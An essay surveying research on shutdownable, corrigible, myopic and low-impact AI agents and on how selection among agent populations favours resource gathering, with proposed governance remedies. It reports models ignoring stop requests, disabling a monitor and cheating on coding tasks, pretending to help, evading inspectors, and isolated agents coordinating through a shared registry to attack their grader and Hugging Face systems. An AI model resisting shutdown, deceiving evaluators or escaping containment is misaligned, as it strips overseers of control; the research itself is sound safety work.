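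An agent that is compensated for whatever it would lose in a shutdown may still gather resources for its normal goal, and it has no reason to make its successors obedient. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It wouldn't accept even a slight delay to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button, because the compensation already covers its losses. An agent that always obeys could therefore build successors that nobody can stop.

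*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length. Such an agent is neutral about when it gets shut down, so it won't give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown, but it can still accumulate money for its user. In Thornley's example, an agent trying to increase its user's bank balance can add $1 now, or add nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. It chooses to wait for the $3, and because it ignores the probabilities of different lifespans, it would do so even if it would probably be shut down first.

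Thornley responds to the problem of successors by arguing that exact copies of a neutral agent are neutral too. An agent that wanted a successor without this trait would probably have to set up a training process, which people could watch for. This is reassuring about shutdown, but it doesn't limit how many agents get made. Thornley accepts that an agent might make new agents simply because many of them would get more done.

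In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) scores an agent on five things, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting impact, and doing the task, for which the reward is capped. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a corrigible agent can still leave people worse off. This design does benefit the human on average, provided that shutdown is safe on average and that the overseer switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown. In the sales fleet, though, the overseer is the company, which profits from leaving the agents on, and other people who need computing power cannot switch them off.

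Nayebi also proved an upper limit on the probability that an agent fails when it has learned its scores imperfectly. Even a low probability matters in a large fleet. If each of 985 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious failure, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails.

Current models usually stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting a stop request into a recorded task and giving the model a way to check that the request was genuine. Over 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks and in 1.4% of tests on real developers' sessions. At a rate of 1.4%, an order to stop all 985 sales agents would leave about 14 running.

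If those failures were random, repeating the order would probably stop the remaining agents. But if they came from lasting differences between variants, each order would remove the obedient agents and leave the others running. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7% of the time, and Fable 5 failed to comply 0.0% of the time. If a fleet contained both models and they failed at those rates, nearly all the agents still running after a stop order would be Qwen agents.

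### Myopic agents

A fully myopic agent has a discount rate γ of 0, so it gives no weight to rewards that arrive after its current action. If Omohundro's chess robot were myopic, it would have no reason to acquire materials for future games. But selection acts on a habit's later consequences even if the system with the habit ignores them. The trading bots had no model of the future, yet those that reinvested heavily still took over.

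Myopia doesn't even guarantee short-sighted behaviour, as Hudson (2025) shows in *Corrigibility Transformation*. The method turns almost any goal, including a long-term one, into a myopic and corrigible version. It gives the agent the option of refusing updates to its goal at no cost, then rewards each action as soon as the agent chooses it:

reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates

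reward = Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses them

Q is a forecast of how well the original goal would do in the long run if the agent took action a in state s and refused updates. The small bonus δ makes accepting updates the better choice. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, with a forecast of 10, or first take a detour to disable a shutdown signal, with a forecast of 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting updates gives a reward of 10.1, which is more than any alternative. The robot considers only this immediate reward, but the reward includes a forecast of long-run results.

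Until an update arrives, the agent therefore acts as it would under the original goal. Hudson tested the idea by prompting three language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal and knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal they did so 1% of the time, but they cheated in 92% of cases, compared with 87% under the ordinary goal. An agent with a corrigible version of a goal that favours gathering computing power would presumably gather just as much until someone intervened.

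Hudson also describes myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which rewards the agent according to a human's forecast instead of its own. If a manager approves of steps that expand the business, agents that optimise only for the next approval will expand it.

### Low-impact agents

An impact penalty is meant to stop an agent from causing large side effects that its designers forgot to rule out. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, develops a version called attainable utility preservation. It rewards the agent for its task and penalises it for changing its own ability to pursue a range of other goals. With n such goals, we can write it as

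R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at the i-th other goal after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. A factory robot that spills paint becomes less able to achieve the many goals that involve a clean floor, so it receives a penalty. Turner found that the agent behaved cautiously but effectively even when the other goals were randomly generated.

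The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Extra money or computing power would make an agent better at almost any other goal, so the penalty discourages it from acquiring them. Nayebi's version is for agents that can't observe everything. It compares the values the agent expects before and after it acts, and can include a working off switch among the things to preserve.

But agents that each have a small impact can have a large one together. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 spare servers. Renting one adds 0.01 to an agent's task reward and changes its average ability to achieve other goals by 0.001. If λ is 5, the penalty is 0.005 and the agent rents the server. A second server wouldn't help with its task, so it stops at one. A thousand such agents rent every server, because each penalty compares one agent's action with that agent doing nothing, and no penalty depends on the total.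 Raising λ to 20 would leave the servers unrented, but then no agent would have even the one it needed.

The penalty can also miss resources that pass through an agent to its owner. A sales agent that hands over its profit every evening may be no more capable the next morning, even though the company is richer. Soares and colleagues distrusted penalties because an agent that still wants the forbidden result has a reason to look for ways around them. They compared adding a penalty to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. The agents in the fleet don't need to look for a way around the penalty, because paying the owner is their job.

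### Agents with limited ambition

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing sales agent that has to earn $1,000 a month could stop searching once it found a plan likely to work, so it would have little reason to seek control of a bank. However, satisficing allows any plan that meets the threshold, including an extreme one. A modest target also doesn't rule out extreme plans if the agent tries to make success as certain as possible, as Bostrom's agent does when it keeps counting its 32 paperclips.

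Quantilising, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with extreme plans more directly. Designers start with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those that human staff would take. A 10% quantiliser ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the best 10%, weighted by how common they are. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm from one choice is at most ten times that of an action drawn from that distribution.

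That guarantee covers a single choice, so the limit on the fleet's total expected harm rises with the number of agents. An owner can also undo much of the restraint by choosing among the results. One pick from a 10% quantiliser falls, on average, at the top 5% mark of ordinary actions. If the owner runs ten quantilisers on the same problem and uses the highest-scoring answer, the average moves to about the top 1% mark. Copying the agents with the best results every month would have a similar effect, even though no agent searched for the most extreme plan.

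### What the limits cost

If limits slow growth, variants without them will gradually replace those that have them, though this takes longer if the unlimited variants start out rare. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that some solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and his main example is Thornley's proposal. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained agents that are neutral about how long the game lasts to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button makes the game longer. In Thorstad's version, the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent learns to press it when the extra time lets it collect more coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If one coin were available in the short game and 99 in the long one, the neutral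 agent would collect 50 on average.

The disadvantage could be much smaller in business, where owners usually decide how long an agent runs. A company that wants another month of sales can leave its agents on, and a neutral agent will use the extra time well. In theory, Hudson's method doesn't reduce performance until someone requests an update. It might even improve performance, because the agent doesn't use resources to resist updates, and people may cooperate more willingly with an agent they can correct.

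The size of the cost matters a great deal. Suppose agents without limits grow by 10% a month and start as 1% of the population:

| Monthly growth of agents with limits | Time for agents without limits to reach half the population |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years |
| 9% | 42 years |
| 9.9% | 421 years |
| 10% | Never |

A limit that costs a tenth of a percentage point of growth would probably outlast the market it was designed for.

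Rivals can also exploit an agent's obedience. Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. But Qwen also ignored 47.5% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench tasks when it couldn't check where they came from. A company whose competitors planted such requests would have a reason to buy agents that are harder to stop. Letting agents check a signature on each request could remove that reason. When a signature check was available, Fable 5's non-compliance with genuine requests on those tasks fell from 23% to zero.

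Selection can also favour limits such as corrigibility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Christiano with the idea that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. Buyers could add to this effect, since few companies want an agent that ignores instructions. If their preference raised the growth of corrigible agents to 10.5% a month, rivals growing at 10% would lose share.

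Buyers have much less reason to want limits such as impact penalties or modest targets than to want corrigibility. An owner who wants more money can use an agent that earns it and stops on request. A strong impact penalty or a modest target reduces what the owner gets, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Markets may therefore select for obedient agents without these limits, which would gather as many resources as their owners want.

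### When the parts interact

Several agents can also produce growth that none of them aims at. Suppose a company rents out computing power, and each month one agent forecasts demand and adds a 5% safety margin. A purchasing agent buys enough servers to meet the forecast. A pricing agent then offers discounts until customers are using all of them, and the next forecast starts from these higher sales. If every step succeeds, capacity grows by 5% a month and triples in under two years, although each agent has a narrow, short-term job. Shutting down the pricing agent would break the loop, but only until the company gave the job to another agent.

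In one of Critch's stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, automated trading organisations start to build factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five others a day until it uses up its resources and shuts down. Even if each lasted only one day, a single factory would lead to nearly ten million after ten days. Every factory has a short life and a limited supply, yet together they cover the Earth. Real factories would run short of materials and permits much sooner, so the story is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a prediction.

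Turner imagines a less dramatic case, in which smaller firms build AI systems that compete for people's attention as intensely as Facebook does. Thousands of narrow systems end up competing for human resources, and people can't easily remove them. Turner calls this scenario implausibly specific and uses it only to illustrate how people could lose control without any system having broad goals.

Corrigibility helps less here because the agents may answer to different people. If a hundred companies each own part of a loop, it's possible that no single company can stop the whole loop, even if every agent fully obeys its owner.

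### Owners who can stop

Even so, people are much better off with obedient agents than with agents that resist. The company could shut down nearly all its sales agents on any day of the two years, and a government could order it to. Thorstad doubts that securing this ability is as difficult as many researchers think. He argues that an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares at all about people's preferences has a reason to comply, although somebody still has to make the request.

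An owner who can stop its agents from expanding may still be unwilling to do so alone. Suppose two companies each start with 100 agents and grow by 10% a month. If one stops expanding after a year, at 314 agents, and the other continues, the other has 76% of their combined fleet at the end of the second year. If both stop, each keeps half. Corrigible agents make an agreement to stop possible because they will do what the companies have agreed. The companies must still be able to check on each other, and the agreement must also bind new competitors.

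Coordination among owners also doesn't ensure that they will use their control well. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which proposes making corrigibility a model's central aim, acknowledges that this needs careful governance to prevent misuse. Hudson warns that an agent that accepts updates can be redirected from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves narrow private interests, and suggests regulation or oversight bodies to decide who may make updates and which updates are allowed. If the owners mainly want growth, more obedient agents will help them achieve it.

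### Tests of whole groups

To decide between the worry and these replies, researchers would need to know how much each limit slows growth in commercial use, what owners do with their profits, and whether limits that hold for one agent also hold for a group. Most of the evidence on shutdown comes from agents tested one at a time, as in the experiments by Biyani and colleagues. Such tests can miss behavior that emerges in groups. The agents in Vaid's experiments rarely cheated alone but usually did once they had seen a teammate get away with it.

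A similar experiment could measure resource use by giving groups of one, ten and a hundred agents the same amount of work, the same cap per agent and access to a shared supply of computing power. The individual limits would be restraining the group if total use levelled off once the group had enough to do the work, but not if it kept rising with the number of agents. Researchers could then tell one agent to stop, see whether the others took over its share, and finally tell the whole group to stop.

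The experiment should also include an owner, either a person or a program, who can spend the group's earnings on more copies of the agents. The sales fleet grew because its owner spent the profits this way, so a test of the agents alone would have found nothing wrong.

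## Which measures act on selection, and which does each mechanism defeat?

Halving the cap on each sales agent would have delayed the fleet's growth by only about seven months. A rule against adding agents, which acts on the population rather than on individual agents, would have stopped that growth immediately.

Hendrycks gives a general reason for such measures, which he calls goal subordination. A system with a well-chosen goal may still fail to achieve it because of what the systems around it do. It may hand parts of the job to others that have their own aims, or many systems with the same aim may together defeat it. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat, although both agencies worked for the same government. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly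 points out that a system can work as intended when evaluators test it alone, yet contribute to serious harm across a network.

Gathering spreads if the gatherers' growth advantage, s = k × g − c − d, is positive and systems pass the habit to their successors. The advantage is positive when the growth that gathering adds, k × g, is greater than the growth it takes away, c, plus the rate at which people shut gatherers down for it, d. These conditions suggest that people could try to stop successors from inheriting the habit, change which systems they keep, weaken the link between resources and copies, or end the contest between owners.

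### Breaking the inheritance

Limiting the number of systems may do nothing by itself to prevent selection for resource seeking. The owners of the trading bots closed ten for every ten they copied, so there were never more than a hundred, yet the bots that reinvested 80% took over in four years. Stopping them would have required controlling what each new bot inherited.

Suppose a regulator requires every new bot to start from an approved file that sets reinvestment at 20%. After the first year, the owners again add one bot for each of the ten richest and close ten others, but the new bots all reinvest 20%. The population still contains only ten bots that reinvest 80%, so average reinvestment stays at 26%. The approved file cancels the gain from selection, as the cautious technician's edits did.

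Rana and Singh want agents to be signed and revocable, which would help to enforce such a rule. A digital signature is a code that an approved developer calculates from a file using a secret key. Changing a single setting makes the signature invalid, so a server that checks signatures would refuse to run the altered agent. If the developer revoked a variant's signature, every server that checks signatures would stop running it.

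Signature checks have some gaps. An agent's memory changes as it works, so somebody has to approve each new memory file, wipe it, or let unapproved habits through. A signature also shows only that a file is the approved one, not what habits it produces, so if the approved version gathers resources, its copies will too. And people can run open-weight models, including the many derivatives of Qwen, on machines that don't check signatures.

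Rana and Singh propose further limits for high-impact agents. The agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, which would stop them from using their earnings to make copies of themselves. They would run in sandboxes, which restrict what they can reach, and an independent log would record their riskier actions. Developers would also have to test whether the agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

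The lineage records that Rana and Singh want would help people measure selection but would not weaken it. With n unrelated versions, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n between a version's resource gathering and its number of successors. A hundred versions would be enough to notice a correlation of 0.3, which is three times the chance level. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 as clearly would take about 3,600 versions, and more if many of them were close relatives.

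### Changing what people keep

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, modelled a population of copies that can either finish a task or follow a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of these choices, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that made it reproduce. If the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations, the lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule. A lineage whose copies all finish the task dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule.

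In this model, selection favors the standard that people actually apply, including their lapses. If people reward rule-breaking in 5% of generations, then 5% of the copies in the fastest-growing lineage break the rule. That share falls to zero only if people never reward rule-breaking. The match is exact because copies that make the unrewarded choice leave no successors, a harsher penalty than most markets impose.

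Brennan and colleagues also considered agents that give the task and the rule fixed weights. As the task becomes more valuable, such an agent eventually pursues it almost every time, even where people never reward breaking the rule. Similarly, if buyers mark agents down by a fixed amount for gathering resources, they may still select the most profitable agents despite the deduction. An outright prohibition avoids this, but experience can't correct a mistaken one.

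A poor standard does more damage when agents search for improvements themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models agents that generate variants of themselves and keep whichever scores highest with an evaluator. If the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, generating more variants only leads the agents to that behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can correct the population, but it may take a long time.

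### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

People can also penalise systems that behave badly. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a system that people judge to be self-directed loses a fraction of its successors. It can respond by really helping people, which in one example leaves it with 10% fewer successors, by pretending to help (15% fewer), or by copying itself outside the channels people control (20% fewer). People misjudge systems 10% of the time. The table compares the successors each type leaves with those of a self-directed system that nobody penalises.

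| Share of successors the penalty removes | Self-directed | Really helping | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

With these numbers, real help wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A penalty of 10% is too weak to make helping worthwhile, while 90% is too strong because judges sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake, a risk that a system avoids if it pretends well.

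More accurate judging widens this range. If the judges were wrong less than about 5.5% of the time, helpful systems would stay ahead of pretenders even under the maximum penalty. But if pretending took fewer resources than helping, no penalty would favour real help. Regulators would therefore need to know how many resources a convincing pretence takes, as well as how often their tests are wrong.

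The effect may not outlast the penalty. Suppose people stop penalising systems and give helpful ones no special support, and that helping leaves a system with 5% fewer successors in each generation. After fifty generations, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems would be about 8% of what it was.

### Taxes, caps and liability

When gathering added 0.09 to growth per generation and also reduced it by 0.04, gatherers had a net advantage of 0.05. A tax that took five-ninths of the surplus they would otherwise use to make copies would cut the added growth to 0.04 and remove their advantage. A tax that slowed gatherers and plain systems equally would leave the advantage at 0.05.

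A cap on how much owners may spend on copying could do the same, but money is easy to move between budgets. A company could pay its rent from the agents' profits and buy more agents with the money it had set aside for rent. Computing power may be easier to cap, since an inspector can measure what a data centre uses without tracing where the money came from.

Liability makes gathering more expensive. Suppose the average gatherer's growth would fall by 0.1 per generation if it paid for all the harm it does to other people. If victims recover half their losses, growth falls by 0.05, which eliminates the gatherers' advantage. If they recover a fifth, growth falls by only 0.02, and an advantage of 0.03 remains.

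All these rules give an advantage to systems that evade them. If a tax lowers the growth of systems that pay it by 0.03 per generation, an otherwise identical system gains an advantage of 0.03 by avoiding the tax, for example by hiding its income or operating in a country that doesn't collect it. Evasion may then spread instead of resource gathering.

A cap on the total number of AI systems could also help preserve the advantage that systems gain from helping people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, some lineages help people because people restore helpful systems first after a failure. If people can do only a limited amount of restoration, each system gets less of it as the AI population grows, until helping may no longer bring a net advantage. Having only people do repairs may help too. If AI systems can't recover without people, a shrinking human population leaves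 them more vulnerable to failures, and under the model's assumptions this prevents them from driving human numbers to zero.

### Central control and resistance

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend that humans keep absolute, complete and centralised control over AI reproduction.

*Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of robots that evolve, describes how central control could work for physical machines. One or a few centres would build all new robots, track their numbers, limit daily production and test each robot before release. They could also have a "kill switch" to halt reproduction. Software needs no factory, so the closest equivalent would probably be control over the data centres that run large models. Hendrycks similarly wants regulators to approve AI systems as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. He notes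 that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years, although aircraft don't copy themselves or adapt to their inspectors, as AI systems might.

Müller and colleagues insist on complete control because partial control selects for whatever escapes it. Just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, an imperfect limit on copying would favour AI systems that could get round it.

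Stricter control makes evasion spread faster through a population of agents. Suppose a population of a million unauthorised agents grows at a rate of 0.3 a month. Inspectors then start shutting agents down at a rate of 0.5 a month, but one agent and its copies hide well enough to be shut down at only 0.05. The hidden agents grow at 0.25 a month while the rest shrink at 0.2. If the hidden agents survive the early months, they will make up half the population after about 31 months. If inspectors had shut down both kinds at a tenth of those rates, this would have taken more than 25 years.

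The strict inspectors still keep the population much smaller. When the hidden line reaches half the population, only about 4,300 agents are left, whereas without inspectors there would have been ten billion. The hidden line takes another two years to bring the total back to a million, which gives the inspectors more than four years altogether to find out how it hides.

Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe because defenders adapt too. He accepts that escaped AI systems would be hard to wipe out, since people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he points out that defenders update their protection long before a new computer virus reaches every machine, even when the virus changes its own code. He thinks escaped systems could threaten humanity's existence only if one improved too fast for anyone to respond.

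His argument is persuasive for agents that evade inspectors by luck, since the inspectors can learn while the hidden line is still small. It is weaker for agents that plan, because they could read about a new inspection method and change their behaviour before anyone used it. Defenders would then lose much of the time that slow selection gives them.

### Who would hold the control?

Complete control over which AI systems can reproduce requires a powerful authority, which would also have great influence over which companies and governments could use those systems. If it approved a system with an undetected flaw, every copy would have the same flaw.

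Central control might also shift selection to a higher level. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes how, in major evolutionary transitions such as the origin of multicellular organisms, entities lost the ability to replicate independently. This suppressed fitness differences among the parts and may have allowed selection to act on the larger wholes. Similarly, if every country controlled AI copying within its borders, selection among programs might stop, but countries with looser limits might grow faster than the rest.

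The main argument for global coordination is that a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order would have no competitors, so it could decide for itself which systems should spread. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, calls such a world order a "singleton" and argues that a good one could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable in a world with many independent powers. Harmful selection could be one of these problems, because any power that held back would lose ground to the others, even if every power saw disaster coming.

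Bostrom's examples of singletons other than a world government include a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten and a moral code that tells its followers to favor one another. Such a code might have trouble getting started. If following it lowered growth by 0.01, and the benefit was 0.1 multiplied by the followers' share of the population, the code would die out if it started below a 10% share and spread if it started above. Bostrom accepts that singletons can be bad, and a bad one would have no rival to resist it.

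Hendrycks instead suggests a coalition he calls an AI Leviathan, in which many AI systems and people would band together to stop any member that tried to dominate the others. He compares this to groups of humans resisting would-be tyrants, which was easier because weapons let weak people defeat strong ones. The coalition would act on selection by shutting down or restraining systems that gathered too many resources.

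It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AI members colluded against people. To prevent collusion, Hendrycks wants AI systems to depend on people, perhaps by designing them so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well. He expects selection to work against this dependence, since AI systems could operate more efficiently without us.

### Redesigning the contest

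*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes failures that reforming one firm might not prevent, so Critch would change how companies and their AI systems interact. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, commented as tkgilbert that roles and market structure explain such failures better than the choices of particular firms. Gilbert would look at whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether an industry is likely to capture its regulators.

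In Critch's story about automated chief executives, the boards need an agreement to keep holding their meetings, rather than better chief executives. Critch therefore thinks an additional researcher could do more good by studying how companies that use AI can bargain with and govern each other than by making each system follow its owner more closely. He mentions antitrust law as one obstacle to such agreements.

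Another participant in the 2021 discussion replied that if each system served its owner well, owners could ask their systems to design the cooperative arrangements. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to become cooperative if they thought others might too. This could make a separate research effort less important, but only if the systems reach an agreement before less careful competitors outgrow them.

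Hendrycks also urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure, and cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as evidence that they can. He says this would be hard because, for example, leaders who are sure they will lose a war unless they give AI systems more autonomy might accept a 10% chance of losing control of them. To make that choice unnecessary, an agreement must let each side check that the other has not given its own systems more autonomy.

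### Measures against each mechanism

| Measure | Does it work against one capable reasoner? | Does it work against selection? | On what condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible agents | Yes | Partly, because owners can stop them | Owners want to stop, and obedience costs little growth |
| Myopic agents | Partly | No | Their rewards don't include forecasts of later results |
| Impact penalties | Yes, for each agent | No, if the agents' effects add up | The penalty counts what the whole group does |
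| Limited ambition | Partly | No, if owners copy the most extreme results | Owners accept results that are good enough |
| A perfectly aligned single system | Yes, for that system | No | It can keep pace with the others or restrain them |
| Replication limits and signed copies | Not reliably | Yes | People control nearly all the machines that could run copies, and new copies start from approved versions |
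| Lineage records | No, though they may reveal what it has acquired | Only by showing where to act | Records are honest and fairly complete |
| Changed standards for buying and keeping | Only if it cares about staying in use | Yes | Buyers can see the trait and rarely make exceptions |
| Taxes, caps and liability | Partly | Yes | Owners and agents can't easily hide or move resources |
| An AI Leviathan | Yes | Yes | No member is stronger than the rest combined, and the AI members don't collude |
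| A binding agreement among owners | Only if it includes limits on each system | Yes | It covers new competitors, and the parties can check on each other |

Perfectly aligning a single system is the clearest example of a measure that defeats instrumental convergence but not selection. Suppose one of a hundred equally large AI systems always does what people would want. It may infer that more computing power would help with its task, but it won't take any if this would harm people. The other ninety-nine still vary, compete and leave successors. If their growth rate is higher by 0.05 per generation because they take the computing power it leaves, the aligned system's share halves about every fourteen generations.

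The aligned system could do better than this by saving as much as its competitors, as Christiano suggests, or by helping people detect and restrain them. But if it became powerful enough to restrain all of them by itself, it would be a singleton, and people would have to be right about its alignment before it gained that power.

A replication limit has nearly the opposite weakness. A trading bot will never look for a way around the limit, so owners who control the copying can stop its behavior from spreading. A capable reasoner may see the limit as an obstacle, because extra copies would help with almost any goal. It could persuade someone to run a copy on an unregistered machine, or give another developer enough of its answers to train a similar model.

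Agents can find routes that the people containing them have overlooked. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to roughly 1,200 agents in separate, isolated computing environments. Brennan and colleagues report that the agents found an internal software registry they could all reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. Much of their activity was aimed at the system that graded them, so this isn't evidence that they wanted to replicate. But agents that did want to replicate could search for gaps in the same way.

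A reasoner can also obey a replication limit and still gather resources, because a single copy can acquire a thousand times as much computing power without replicating. To restrain such a system, people would have to limit its computing power or build it to accept the limit, as research on corrigibility aims to do.
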